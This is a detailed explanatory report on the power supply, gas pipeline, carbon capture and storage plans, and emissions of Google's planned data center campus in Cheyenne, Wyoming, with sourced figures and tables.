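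Nobody has published the capacity of the new Black Hills plants. If it matches the 590 MW, the $1.8 billion works out to about $3,050 per kilowatt, a believable price for gas plants today, but the money could pay for more or less capacity. In August Linn Evans said only that the equipment reserved so far would not cover the full 1.8 GW.

Google is also competing with other data center projects for the attention of the utility, Cheyenne Light. The utility is working on about 3 GW of near-term data center projects and another 2.5 GW of "emerging opportunities", according to *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout* (Howland, 2026). The near-term projects alone total about seven times the utility's record peak demand.

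### Adding up the megawatts

Most of the disagreement about the size of the campus comes from mixing up load, capacity and two different ways of rating turbines.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GW | The data center's planned load | Black Hills Corp. |
| 702 MW | Capacity of AEP's fuel cells | ServerNews |
| 590 MW | The most that Black Hills will supply as grid service | Williams |
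| About 2.1 GW | Contracted resources that Black Hills will manage | Williams |
| 2.76 GW | The 42 turbines in the July permit, under standard test conditions | measuredai |
| 2.20 GW | The same 42 turbines at Cheyenne's altitude | measuredai |
| 1.83 GW | The proposed 56 turbines at Cheyenne's altitude | measuredai |

The grid service and the contracted resources total about 2.7 GW, which matches the "total resource portfolio" that Black Hills announced on 6 October, as summarized in Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026). The contracts run through 2048. Several outlets, including ServerNews, wrongly give 2.7 GW as the size of the data center itself. The number had already appeared in headlines in January, probably from the turbines' test rating, so its match with the October portfolio looks like a coincidence.

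A data center that runs day and night needs more capacity than load because machines break down and need maintenance. The largest single loss at this site would be one combined-cycle unit, which would leave the portfolio with about 2.1 GW, comfortably above the 1.8 GW load. Losing both combined-cycle units would leave only about 1.5 GW, and Google would have to shut down some of its computers or draw on its batteries, which would not last long. Black Hills' terms for very large customers also require each one to have capacity equal to at least 115 percent of its peak load, or 2.07 GW for this site.

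The portfolio's capacity is about 150 percent of the load, well above the required 115 percent. Under that rule it could support a load of about 2.3 GW, so Google may be leaving itself room to grow. The extra capacity could equally be a reserve, since a campus that relies mainly on its own plants needs more backup than a customer of a large grid, where hundreds of other plants can make up for one that fails.

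It is less clear whether the 702 MW of fuel cells counts toward the 2.1 GW. Williams reported that Black Hills stressed that its arrangement and AEP's plant have separate contracts and owners. AEP's contract is with Google. The fuel cells could therefore be additional, which would bring the total to about 3.4 GW.

The fuel cells are more likely part of the 2.1 GW. Black Hills is to buy their output along with the turbines', which makes them a contracted resource in the ordinary sense, even if Google has a separate agreement with AEP about the price. Black Hills also called the 2.7 GW a total. And if Tallgrass gets its amendment, the turbines alone would fall short of 2.1 GW at Cheyenne's altitude. With the fuel cells included, the total comes to about 2.1 GW, with 702 MW from AEP, 1.16 GW from the two big turbines and about 240 MW from the smaller ones.

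Either way, the fuel cells could meet at most 39 percent of a 1.8 GW load, even if they all ran at full power all year. The rest would have to come from turbines or the grid.

### The gas supply

Tallgrass's branch from the Rockies Express Pipeline is 36 inches across, costs $57.3 million and can carry 419,000 dekatherms (419 billion British thermal units) of gas a day, enough to supply about 5.1 GW of heat. Generating 1.8 GW of electricity in efficient plants takes roughly 3.4 GW of heat, so the branch could fuel the whole campus with about a third of its capacity to spare. It could not supply all the turbines in the July permit and the fuel cells at full power at the same time, but many of those turbines are backups.

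The arrangement is vulnerable because every plant on the site depends on the same 7.2 miles of pipe. If that pipe fails, the fuel cells and all the turbines, including the backups, would lose their fuel, and the 590 MW from the grid could supply only a third of the load.

Other data centers with on-site gas plants have had problems. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported in October that developers were damaging turbines and calling in outside companies to fix them because they lacked maintenance expertise. It also described such projects as vulnerable to gas price spikes and pipeline bottlenecks. Google has left the equipment to energy companies, which should reduce the risk of damage. A pipeline company that owns both the gas line and the turbines also has a strong incentive to keep the gas flowing, though it cannot control future gas prices.

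### Can the plants be ready on time?

The schedule has several parts, and they are not equally tight.

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | First major parts for the large turbines start to arrive |
| December 2026 | Decision point in AEP's contract |
| Early 2028 | First service to the data center |
| End of 2028 | Fuel-cell plant fully in service; tax-credit deadline |
| 2030 | Google's demand finishes its ramp-up |

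First service has already slipped by about a year, but early 2028 looks achievable because only the first building will need power then and the temporary turbines are meant to supply it. The grid connection and the gas branch have also been under construction since well before Google's announcement. According to Enerdata's summary, Google's demand will start to rise in 2027, which may refer to power for construction and testing.

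The combined-cycle plant will almost certainly not be finished when the first building is due to start up in early 2028. Tallgrass expects the plant's construction workforce to peak around then, and a plant at the height of construction is usually many months from completion. A delay of a few months would mean running the less efficient small turbines for longer, but it would not matter much because Google's demand will take until 2030 to build up. The plant also depends on financing. Tallgrass asked FERC to rule on part of its plans by 1 September so that it could start raising money that month.

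The fuel cells have the least room for delay. According to measuredai, they must be "installed and ready to go by the end of 2028" to earn the federal investment tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of a project's cost from its tax bill. For fuel cells, the credit can reach 30 percent if the builder meets certain labor rules. On a $4 billion plant, that would be up to $1.2 billion, lowering the cost from $5,700 to about $4,000 per kilowatt. The deadline is probably based on AEP's first order from Bloom, placed in November 2024. Tax rules generally give a project until the end of the fourth year after the year in which construction starts, and buying equipment can count as a start.

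AEP's target for full operation is also the end of 2028, so it has almost no margin for delay. Bloom's factories will also be filling other customers' orders before then. Oracle alone has contracted for up to 2.8 GW, according to ServerNews, four times the Cheyenne order. If some of the cabinets were late, AEP might still claim the credit for the ones already working, depending on how it divides the plant for tax purposes. But if the plant were delayed as long as the data center already has been, all of it would miss the deadline.

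## How the carbon dioxide would be captured and stored

Google has promised to store most of the carbon dioxide from AEP's fuel cells. That will require capture equipment at the cells, a pipeline and a storage site. Tallgrass already runs a storage site in eastern Laramie County, and fuel cells suit capture better than gas turbines do. The capture equipment and the pipeline from the campus are the weakest parts of the plan, because neither has a published design.

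### Why fuel-cell exhaust is easier to capture

Air is 78 percent nitrogen, which passes through a gas turbine and up the stack. Turbines also take in far more air than the fuel needs, to keep the blades from overheating. Carbon dioxide therefore makes up only about 4 percent of a combined-cycle plant's exhaust. A capture plant usually washes the exhaust with a chemical solvent, then heats the solvent to release the carbon dioxide. The heat comes from steam that could otherwise have generated electricity.

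The ceramic plate in a solid oxide fuel cell does most of this separation as a side effect. Only oxygen ions cross it, so the nitrogen stays on the air side and leaves in its own stream. The fuel side gives off carbon dioxide, water vapor and unused fuel. The reaction makes two molecules of water for each molecule of carbon dioxide, so if the cell used all its fuel, this exhaust would be one-third carbon dioxide, about eight times the share in a turbine's exhaust. Condensing the water would then leave almost pure carbon dioxide.

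*Project Tembo*, an entry in an online database of carbon storage projects, puts the ratio at about 12. The entry is a weak source because its text still contains a drafting instruction, but 12 is believable for exhaust with some of the water already removed.

The advantage disappears if the two streams mix. Fuel-cell systems without capture commonly burn the leftover fuel in the spent air to help keep the cells hot, which mixes the carbon dioxide with nitrogen. AEP would need cabinets that send the fuel-side exhaust into a separate pipe, and a network to collect it from about two thousand cabinets across 86.8 acres. Adding the separate pipe after installation would presumably cost more than ordering cabinets with it, so it matters whether the cells AEP bought in January 2026 have one.

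### Unused fuel, water and compression

Operators typically leave 10 to 20 percent of the fuel unused, because running a cell short of fuel can damage it. With 15 percent unused, the dried exhaust would be about two-thirds carbon dioxide and one-third hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Tallgrass's system could not accept that mixture. The Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub's *Subpart RR Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification Plan* (2025), which Tallgrass wrote for federal regulators, requires more than 95 percent carbon dioxide, less than 0.5 percent hydrogen, and less than 0.4 percent carbon monoxide.

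AEP could burn the leftover fuel in pure oxygen, which produces only more carbon dioxide and water but requires an oxygen plant. Or it could react the carbon monoxide with steam to make hydrogen and carbon dioxide, then separate the hydrogen and feed it back to the fuel cells. This saves fuel but requires more equipment.

The water is simpler to remove because most of it condenses as the exhaust cools. The reaction makes about 0.8 tonnes of water for every tonne of carbon dioxide. After condensation, a drying unit has to bring the remaining water below the hub's limit of 150 parts per million, because wet carbon dioxide forms an acid that corrodes steel.

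Finally, compressors squeeze the gas until it becomes supercritical, a state in which it is nearly as dense as a liquid but flows more like a gas. The fuel cells would emit roughly 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran continuously at full output and about 60 percent efficiency. Capturing 90 percent, Google's target at another plant, would yield about 1.9 million tonnes. Compression typically takes around 100 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so compressing that amount would require about 22 MW of continuous power, or 3 percent of the fuel cells' output.

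Other industries use all of these steps, but combining them on a large fuel-cell plant is new. Williams described the Cheyenne project as among the first large-scale plans to pair fuel cells with carbon capture for this kind of data center. In February 2025, Bloom announced a carbon capture partnership with Chart Industries, which makes gas-processing equipment. The partnership shows that Bloom is working on the problem, but an announcement is weaker evidence than operating data from a plant.

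### Tallgrass's pipeline and wells

The storage site, the Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub, takes its carbon dioxide from Tallgrass's Trailblazer pipeline. Tallgrass converted 392 miles of the former natural gas line across Nebraska, Colorado and Wyoming in a $1.5 billion project, according to WRI's *Community Benefits Snapshot*. The line began carrying carbon dioxide from Midwestern ethanol plants in September 2025, AP (2025) reported. Fermentation gives off nearly pure carbon dioxide, so the gas needs little more than drying and compression. As of August 2026, both connected emitters were in Nebraska.

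The federal Bureau of Land Management (BLM, 2025) reviewed plans that include a 30,000-horsepower compressor station and about 28 miles of pipeline to distribute the gas at the Wyoming end. The hub has six injection wells, all Class VI, the US permit category for permanent carbon dioxide storage. The table shows Tallgrass's plans for the wells as of August 2025.

| Well | Planned total, million tonnes | Planned years of injection |
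|---|---|---|
| Azalea | 45 | 30 |
| Barberry | 31.3 | 25 |
| Cypress | 15.5 | 15 |
| Juniper | 13 | 18 |
| Spirea | 10 | 15 |
| Old Barberry | 2 | 1.5 |
| All six | 116.8 | |

All six wells had construction permits by then, but only Juniper had permission to inject. Tallgrass was still preparing at least one of the others in mid-2026. *Eastern Wyoming Sequestration Hub*, another entry in the project database, lists a June 2026 permit for the Old Barberry injection well.

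One outside count also lists six wells but puts their design capacity at 5.1 million tonnes a year. According to the official documents, each well can take up to 1.5 million tonnes a year, or 9 million for all six. The lower figure may be an average. If Tallgrass spread each well's planned total evenly over its lifetime, the five longer-lived wells would together take about 5.2 million tonnes a year.

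The planned storage is large enough for Google's carbon dioxide, which would total 38 million tonnes over the 20 years of AEP's contract, about a third of the planned total. No single well could take the 1.9 million tonnes a year, so Tallgrass would have to use at least two. Juniper could contribute little, because its current permit limits it to 7 million tonnes, less than five years' injection at the full rate. Tallgrass's plan to store 13 million tonnes there depends on a change to that permit.

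But Tallgrass designed the hub for other customers. It announced plans with the grain company ADM in 2022 and the ethanol producer POET in 2025, and the space left for Google depends on how much they and others have reserved. More storage may become available nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) lists another Tallgrass application for Class VI wells, which must be for a site outside Wyoming because Wyoming issues its own permits. That site may be the *Western Nebraska Sequestration Hub*, a proposed seven-well site in Kimball County, just across the state line, with a planned 129.4 million tonnes of storage.

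*Underground Injection Control Class VI Permit 2022-235v1.1-Juniper I-1* (2025), issued by the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality, allows the injection of carbon dioxide from ethanol, ammonia and power plants, so the type of source should not be an obstacle. The permit does not name any particular power plant.

The carbon dioxide would need a pipeline to reach the wells, but a search of the public filings up to August 2026 found none running east from the campus. According to the coordinates in its permit, Juniper is roughly 25 to 30 miles east of the campus, and the closest of the other wells is about eight miles nearer. The *Project Tembo* entry describes the gas traveling through Trailblazer, which is plausible because Trailblazer already feeds the hub, but that route would also need a connection from the campus. In October, Williams reported that AEP had not released any transport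 or storage arrangements.

### How Wyoming permits and watches the wells

Wyoming has had authority over Class VI wells since September 2020, according to the Global CCS Institute, an organization that promotes carbon capture. In most other states, the EPA has this authority. Wyoming DEQ (2024) describes two main stages. A company first applies for permission to build the well, and the public can comment. After drilling and testing, the company applies again for permission to inject.

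Permitting for Juniper took 27 months. Tallgrass applied in March 2023, got its construction permit in September 2024, drilled the well that autumn and received authorization to inject on 27 June 2025. The department's outline of the process includes a second public notice before injection, but the department classed Juniper's final step as a minor modification, and the permit requires public notice only for larger changes. Neighbors therefore probably had no second formal chance to comment.

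The carbon dioxide would go into the Lyons Sandstone, a layer about 51 feet thick and 9,124 feet down at Juniper. About 500 feet of shale and siltstone directly above it form the seal. The water in the sandstone contains 213,000 milligrams of dissolved solids per liter, more than 20 times the legal limit for a potential drinking-water source. Tallgrass's survey found no faults crossing the area where the company expects the gas to spread.

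Old boreholes are a more practical concern than the rock, because carbon dioxide can rise through a badly sealed one. Tallgrass identified three abandoned wells in the storage area that reach the sandstone. One, Fritz 1, lacked adequate cement plugs, and Tallgrass said it would repair the well before injecting. The project database lists an October 2025 permit for Fritz 1, which may be for that repair.

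At Juniper, Tallgrass must keep injection pressure below 90 percent of the level that would fracture the sandstone, record pressure and flow continuously, and test the well's integrity every year. It also samples groundwater every quarter and checks the soil for escaping gas. Every two years it must update its model of where the carbon dioxide is going. The semiannual reports it must submit to the state include the volume injected each month, so they are the best source for the hub's operating record.

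In its own assessment, Tallgrass rates the risk of leaks from pipes and wells as minor and the risk of leaks through the rock as negligible. EPA (2025) evaluated the monitoring plan and said that its decision was not an endorsement of the project.

The permit also has rules for earthquakes. If people feel one above magnitude 3.4 within ten miles of the well, Tallgrass must cut the injection rate and vent carbon dioxide from its surface equipment. If one above magnitude 4.0 causes confirmed damage, Tallgrass must shut down. Such earthquakes are unlikely, since Tallgrass found no recorded earthquakes within 40 miles over the past century. But during any long stoppage at the wells, the data center in Cheyenne would still need power, and the fuel cells would have to release their carbon dioxide into the air unless it could go to another well.

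### Who is liable after the wells close

Tallgrass is responsible for the site while it operates and for a monitoring period afterwards. For Juniper alone, the state required $21.4 million in bonds and cash before injection began. About $11.2 million is for monitoring and closing the site, $9.6 million for emergencies and $0.6 million for plugging the injection well. Tallgrass must also carry liability insurance.

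The state will certify the site as closed only when Tallgrass can show through monitoring and modeling that the carbon dioxide is not expected to endanger drinking water. Tallgrass projects from its model that the underground plumes will settle by 2065, ten years after the last injection. Under a 2022 Wyoming law, the state can then take over ownership of the gas and the long-term liability, but no sooner than 20 years after injection ends.

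A state fund pays for monitoring after that. Tallgrass pays a fee into the fund while it injects carbon dioxide, and must add more at closure if the fund looks too small. This lets Wyoming charge Tallgrass for foreseeable costs, but taxpayers could still have to pay if an expensive problem appeared decades later, after the liability had passed to the state.

### What neighbors have said about the hub

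Tallgrass has a better reputation than most carbon dioxide pipeline companies, at least along the route. In 2024 it signed an agreement with Bold Alliance, a landowners' and environmental group, that included protections for landowners and money for local projects. WRI called it the first of its kind. Jane Kleeb, whose group Bold Nebraska had fought other carbon pipelines, told AP that other energy companies should show communities as much respect as Tallgrass had.

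That praise comes from Nebraska, but people living beside the compressor station and wells in Wyoming have different concerns. The anonymous rancher who complained about a lack of oversight at the station also claimed to have heard from contractors and employees that Tallgrass had always planned to add carbon dioxide from the data center's power plants. The rancher said the company was expanding the station and planned more wells north of Interstate 80. None of this has been independently confirmed, though Google's November promise makes the claim about the power plants more believable.

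Tallgrass does not appear to have answered the rancher publicly. Kyle Quackenbush, a Tallgrass vice president, gave the company's general position when he advised other pipeline companies to "take those concerns seriously", according to The Answer Detroit's *Carbon capture pipelines have struggled to advance*. In Colorado, the Hume family is fighting similar gas and carbon storage infrastructure near its farm, as DiFelice (2026) describes in *One Family's Fight Against Big Oil's Biggest Boondoggle*, written for the campaign group Food & Water Watch.

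A pipeline accident is the main immediate danger to people nearby. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and can collect near the ground, where it displaces oxygen. *Google touts fossil fuel-powered data center with almost no emissions* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a 2020 pipeline rupture at Satartia, Mississippi, that forced an evacuation and caused several people to lose consciousness. A new pipeline from the campus would bring that risk, however small, to landowners who do not face it now.

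### What the federal tax credit is worth

Companies that store carbon dioxide can claim a federal tax credit known as 45Q, after its section of the tax code. The rate is $85 per tonne for projects that meet wage and apprenticeship rules, and it starts to rise with inflation in 2027. Storing 1.9 million tonnes a year would earn about $162 million, or about $26 per megawatt-hour when spread over the fuel cells' full output.

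The credit lasts 12 years from the day the capture equipment enters service, for a total of about $1.9 billion before inflation. That is nearly half the cost of the $4 billion fuel-cell plant, though the money also has to cover capture, transport and storage. The credit normally goes to the owner of the capture equipment, who can pass it to the company that stores the carbon dioxide.

To qualify for the credit, a power plant's equipment must be designed to capture at least 75 percent of the generating unit's carbon dioxide. If AEP or a partner wants the credit, Google's statement that "most" of the carbon dioxide would be captured should therefore mean at least 75 percent by design. Actual capture could be lower if the equipment often broke down.

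The credit gives the companies a good reason to build capture equipment but only a weak reason to build it quickly. The 12 years begin when the equipment starts running, so a late start postpones the money without reducing it, provided construction begins before 2033. AEP's power contract lasts eight years longer than the credit. During those years, capture would still cost money to run but would no longer earn federal payments, so whether it continued would depend on Google's contract or a new source of income.

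### Broadwing and earlier capture projects

Google has made a similar promise in Illinois, where it agreed in October 2025 to buy most of the power from Broadwing, a planned gas plant of more than 400 MW in Decatur. According to Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project*, the plant will capture about 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and store it in ADM's Class VI wells next door. Broadwing and the Cheyenne fuel cells total about 1.1 GW, which may be the source of Udinmwen's 1 GW figure.

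Capture will be harder at Broadwing than at Cheyenne because Broadwing must treat ordinary gas-plant exhaust, but storage will be easier because the wells are on the same industrial site. Google also disclosed much more about Broadwing, including the capture rate, the wells and a target of early 2030 for commercial operation. Reuters' *Google backs US gas power plant with carbon capture* (2025) gave a less precise date, the early 2030s, and reported that Google had not published the financial terms. If AEP keeps to its 2028 schedule, Broadwing will probably start too late for Cheyenne to learn from it.

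Carbon dioxide stored at ADM's site has already moved into an underground area where the company had no approval to store it, and the EPA ordered better monitoring in 2025. Agarwal wrote that no threat to water supplies had been reported.

Experience with capture at gas-fired power plants is limited. From 1991 to 2005, a plant in Bellingham, Massachusetts, captured roughly 300 tonnes a day from part of its exhaust for sale to food and drink companies. Cheyenne would need to capture about 5,200 tonnes a day. Net Zero Teesside in England, a gas plant of about 740 MW, is a closer match in size. Its owners plan to start in 2028 and capture up to 2 million tonnes a year.

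Most of the longer experience with carbon capture and storage comes from other industries. Agarwal cited a count of 21 US industrial facilities using it in fall 2025, in fields such as natural gas processing, fertilizer and biofuels. Only five put the carbon dioxide in deep saltwater formations like the Lyons Sandstone. The others used it to push more oil or gas out of the ground.

Two large coal-fired projects, Boundary Dam in Saskatchewan and Petra Nova in Texas, showed that equipment can remove around 90 percent of the carbon dioxide from the exhaust it treats. Over time, both captured less than planned, partly because of breakdowns and shutdowns. A capture rate for Cheyenne will be of little use unless it covers the whole year, including the hours when the capture equipment is off.

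### What Google and AEP have not disclosed

AEP wants the plant's lifecycle emissions to be close to zero, but according to Williams it had published neither the capture technology nor the capture rate by mid-October. Google's announcement three weeks later gave the amount only as "most" and named Tallgrass's hub as the destination. It did not specify how AEP will separate the gas, how much it must capture or who will build the pipeline.

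Capture also has no public start date. AEP's target of December 2028 is for the fuel cells, which can generate electricity without capture. Using wells that already have permits would save time, since Tallgrass would not have to repeat Juniper's 27-month process. The companies would still have to design, get permits for and build the capture plant and the connecting line in about two years to have them ready at the same time as the fuel cells.

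The companies have not said what happens if carbon capture is late. Google could have a contract that fines AEP for every tonne of carbon dioxide it releases, or one that lets the fuel cells run for years without capture. The publicly known deadlines favor finishing the fuel cells first. AEP could lose a tax credit worth up to $1.2 billion if it doesn't finish them by the end of 2028, and Google needs their electricity. There is no comparable publicly known penalty for finishing the capture plant late.

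## How much of the site's emissions the capture would cover

If AEP captures 90 percent of the fuel cells' carbon dioxide, it will keep about 1.9 million tonnes a year out of the air. The campus would still release roughly 2.5 to 4.3 million tonnes a year once it is fully built, more than nine-tenths of it from gas turbines for which there is no firm capture plan. These estimates depend heavily on how the owners run the plants.

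### The fuel cells' share

Running at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year, the 702 MW plant would generate 6.15 million megawatt-hours (MWh). In its technical specifications, Bloom Energy (2025) gives emissions of 308 to 378 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh. The range reflects efficiency, which falls as the cells age. Its midpoint is about 0.34 tonnes, so the calculation is:

- 6.15 million MWh × 0.34 tonnes per MWh = about 2.1 million tonnes a year
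- 2.1 million tonnes × 90 percent = about 1.9 million tonnes captured

At the two ends of Bloom's range, the plant would emit 1.9 or 2.3 million tonnes before capture.

The 90 percent capture rate is an assumption based on Broadwing, because Google has promised only that "most" of the emissions at Cheyenne would be captured. At 75 percent, the minimum design standard for the federal tax credit, storage would be about 1.6 million tonnes a year. At 51 percent, the lowest whole percentage that counts as "most", it would be just over 1 million tonnes.

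### What the turbines will emit

The air permit lists the site's potential greenhouse gas emissions as 10.4 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That unit converts other greenhouse gases, such as methane, into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. US air permits normally use short tons, which would make the figure about 9.4 million metric tonnes. The permit also covers the fuel cells, which may account for some of the total. But the 42 permitted turbines could account for most of it, since they would emit a little over 8 million tonnes if they all ran at full power all year.

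They won't do that, because together with the fuel cells they could generate about 2.9 GW, far more than the 1.8 GW load, and many of them are backups. Data centers also rarely draw their full planned load all year. Sales to the wider grid could push emissions up again.

A realistic estimate needs an emission rate for each kind of turbine. The efficiency rating of the two large combined-cycle units implies about 0.31 tonnes per MWh, and 0.35 allows for less efficient operation in practice. For simple-cycle turbines, Bloom Energy gives about 0.515 tonnes per MWh in a slide comparing them with its own product. Bloom has an interest in making turbines look bad, but another estimate supports its figure. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that a Texas plant with the same general type of turbine could emit 4.5 million tons a year from 933 MW,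 which works out to about 0.5 tonnes per MWh.

The table applies these rates to three ways of running the site. In each, the fuel cells run at full output, AEP captures 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, and the turbines supply the rest of the load. The amounts are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

| Operating pattern | From turbines | Whole site before capture | Released after capture | Share captured |
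|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw of 1.44 GW, both large units running | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 43% |
| Constant 1.8 GW, both large units running | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 34% |
| Constant 1.8 GW, one large unit out all year | 4.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 30% |

The middle pattern is close to the best the site could achieve at full load, because it requires the large units to run at about 95 percent of capacity without a break. Ordinary maintenance would move actual operation closer to the third pattern. Drawing grid power would lower the site's own emissions but might only move them elsewhere, since Black Hills' new plants for Google will also burn gas.

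Before 2030, total emissions should be lower while the campus fills up, but the temporary turbines emit more carbon dioxide per MWh than the large units. If the fuel cells start before their capture equipment does, none of the emissions in those years will be captured.

Ehsan reported the day after Google's announcement that capture on Tallgrass's turbines was still under engineering study. Such a study comes before any decision to build. Capturing 90 percent from the two large units would add about 3 million tonnes a year in the middle pattern, bringing the site's total to 4.9 million. But Tallgrass would then need nearly all of the average yearly injection it has planned for its storage hub, leaving little room for the ethanol plants that already use it.

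### Why the percentages differ

The fuel cells make up 26 percent of the 2.7 GW portfolio that Enerdata described, but that figure understates their role because much of the portfolio is backup that will sit idle for most of the year. If the fuel cells run constantly, they could supply 39 percent of the 1.8 GW load that Black Hills Corp. gives for the project.

The share of carbon dioxide captured differs from both percentages because it also depends on the capture rate. Multiplying the 39 percent by a 90 percent capture rate gives about 35 percent. This nearly matches the table's middle pattern because fuel cells and large combined-cycle units emit about the same amount per MWh. If "most" means a capture rate of only 51 percent, the capture would cover about a fifth of the site's carbon dioxide.

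The permit's 9.4 million tonnes is a legal maximum that the site will almost certainly never reach. Dividing a realistic amount of captured carbon dioxide by that maximum would also give about a fifth, but the comparison is unfair to Google.

### Methane that leaks before the gas arrives

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines. A tonne of methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, and about 83 times as much over 20 years. The permit's greenhouse-gas figure covers only the site, so it leaves out these leaks.

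Estimates of US methane leakage vary widely. Two large aircraft surveys published in 2024 found average losses of about 1.6 percent of gas production across a dozen basins and about 3 percent across six regions. In the second survey, individual areas ranged from under 1 percent to almost 10 percent. Neither average is specific to the gas that will reach Cheyenne. Some of the methane also comes from wells drilled mainly for oil, so attributing all of it to gas customers overstates their share.

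At a constant 1.8 GW load, the campus would use about 2 million tonnes of methane a year. The next table shows how much warming the leaks would add, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Share of production that leaks | Added warming over 100 years | Added warming over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.6% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 1.8 | 5.1 |

A leakage rate of 3 percent would cancel nearly all the benefit of capturing 1.9 million tonnes, even on the 100-year measure. On the 20-year measure, a rate of 1.6 percent would more than cancel it.

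Leakage also affects whether AEP can achieve its aim of near-zero lifecycle emissions for the fuel-cell plant, since "lifecycle" normally includes the fuel supply. With 90 percent capture, the plant itself would release about 0.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Leaks of 1.6 to 3 percent in its share of the gas would add 0.4 to 0.7 million tonnes on the 100-year measure. The total would be far below the 2.1 million tonnes the plant would emit without capture, but not close to zero. To achieve near-zero emissions, AEP would need another fuel or gas from wells and pipelines that leak unusually little. Bloom's cells can also use biogas or hydrogen blends, but Williams reported that the plant's final fuel mix was undisclosed.

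### Google's goals for 2030

Google has two main climate goals for 2030. First, it wants to run on carbon-free energy every hour on every grid where it operates. Second, it wants net-zero emissions across its operations and suppliers, which includes halving its emissions from their 2019 level and removing enough carbon dioxide from the air to balance the rest.

The company has been getting further from the second goal. It reported total emissions of about 11.5 million tonnes for 2024, roughly 50% more than in 2019. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the company acknowledged in its June 2026 environmental report that reaching its full climate ambition would take longer. In the middle pattern, the Wyoming campus would release 3.6 million tonnes, almost a third of the company's 2024 total.

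Many of these emissions may never appear in Google's headline total because of how companies account for electricity. Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable electricity as it uses in a year, but that electricity can come from other places and other hours. Many companies then report little or no carbon dioxide from their power. Google's data center emissions fell 12 percent in 2024 even as its energy use grew, according to ESG Today's *Google Adds Gas + Carbon Capture to Data Center Clean Energy Portfolio*. Clean-power purchases help make such a result possible.

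Under annual matching, Google could count electricity from its solar deal in Arkansas against its use in Wyoming. *Google inks deal for massive Arkansas solar and storage project* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the project should provide the regional grid with 2.5 GW of generation and 2.9 GWh of battery storage, with completion planned for 2029. At a typical output for solar panels, it would produce around 5.5 million MWh a year, about a third of what the Cheyenne campus would use at a constant 1.8 GW. The turbines in Cheyenne would still burn just as much gas, but the Arkansas panels could cut emissions by displacing fossil-fuel plants on their own grid.

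Hour-by-hour matching is much stricter, because each hour's electricity has to come from carbon-free plants on the same grid. Solar power from Arkansas at noon can't cover a winter night in Cheyenne. On this measure the campus will fall well short. Even if Google counted the fuel cells as entirely carbon-free and all 590 MW of grid service came from wind farms, the campus would be only 72 percent carbon-free at full load. Google's demand in Cheyenne is due to reach its full level in 2030, the same year as the goal.

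Google can still meet a company-wide target for net emissions by doing more elsewhere. S&P Global reported that it contracted a record 12 GW of clean energy capacity in 2025. But the hourly goal applies to every grid where Google operates, and it looks unachievable in Cheyenne unless Tallgrass adds capture to the large turbines or Google finds a lot of other clean power.

### The turn to gas since 2025

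Before 2025, gas had no visible role in Google's data center strategy, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. In December 2024, Ruth Porat, Google's president and chief investment officer, announced a partnership with Intersect Power, a clean-energy developer that Google has since bought. The partners would build industrial parks with data centers beside new carbon-free power plants (Porat, 2024, *A new approach to data center and clean energy growth*).

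The Broadwing agreement followed in October 2025. A month later, Google announced a data center campus in Armstrong County, Texas, at a site called Goodnight. Crusoe, the developer Google later replaced in Cheyenne, is building the campus with a 933 MW gas plant that has no carbon capture. The plant is meant to power two of the buildings and would not connect to the grid. Google told Cleanview that it had not signed a contract for the plant's power, and a person familiar with the talks said how much Google would use was still undecided.

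Documents from a private meeting of Nebraska utility officials describe a larger proposal for a data center that would use 1 to 3 GW of gas power with carbon capture. They name Tallgrass as a possible gas supplier and carbon dioxide transporter. Tallgrass denied having a partnership for such a project, and Google said it had no contract for the gas plant.

Google is still pursuing other sources of power. It agreed with the utility Xcel Energy to add 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and 300 MW of long-duration batteries to the grid for a data center in Minnesota. In Utah, it will buy 396 MW of geothermal power, which runs day and night without burning fuel, according to JPT's *Fervo, Google Sign 396-MW Agreement*. That supply should start in 2028, the same year as the Cheyenne fuel cells.

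These deals weaken any argument that a data center has to run on gas, but Google could not simply have copied them in Cheyenne. Xcel's large grid can absorb changes in wind output. Cheyenne Light's record peak demand is a quarter of Google's planned load, so a campus running mainly on Wyoming wind would need new long-distance lines, a lot of storage, or both. Google chose a site with easy access to gas and then promised to capture part of the emissions.

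### What "nearly 1 GW" of carbon capture means

Google has contracted for nearly 1 GW of generating capacity with carbon capture across Cheyenne and the Broadwing project in Illinois, according to Sina's *谷歌将向怀俄明州数据中心投资170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the November announcement. Udinmwen rounded this up to 1 GW. The two plants' full capacities total about 1.1 GW, based on the 400 MW figure for Broadwing in Power Magazine's *Google Commits to First U.S. Gas-Fired Power Plant with Integrated CCS*.

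The likely explanation is that Google agreed to buy "most" of Broadwing's power. If its share were 70 percent, or 280 MW, the total would be 982 MW. Google may instead have reduced the combined 1,102 MW by 10 percent to allow for uncaptured carbon dioxide, which would give 992 MW.

Either way, the figure covers two power plants under contract, neither of which captures carbon dioxide yet. It also leaves out gas plants without capture. Even Tallgrass's smaller proposed turbine fleet in Cheyenne would have 1.83 GW of capacity, almost twice the amount in Google's claim.

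### Does buying early help the technology or excuse more gas?

Google argues that buying early helps because its long contracts help pay for the first plants, and later builders learn from them. Those plants also give lenders evidence for setting their terms. When Google announced the Broadwing deal, Michael Terrell, its head of advanced energy, said the company wanted to bring new capture technology to market "while learning and innovating quickly". Tomich (2025) writes in *Google bets on CCS for gas as a climate solution* that Google's support could speed up the Broadwing plant.

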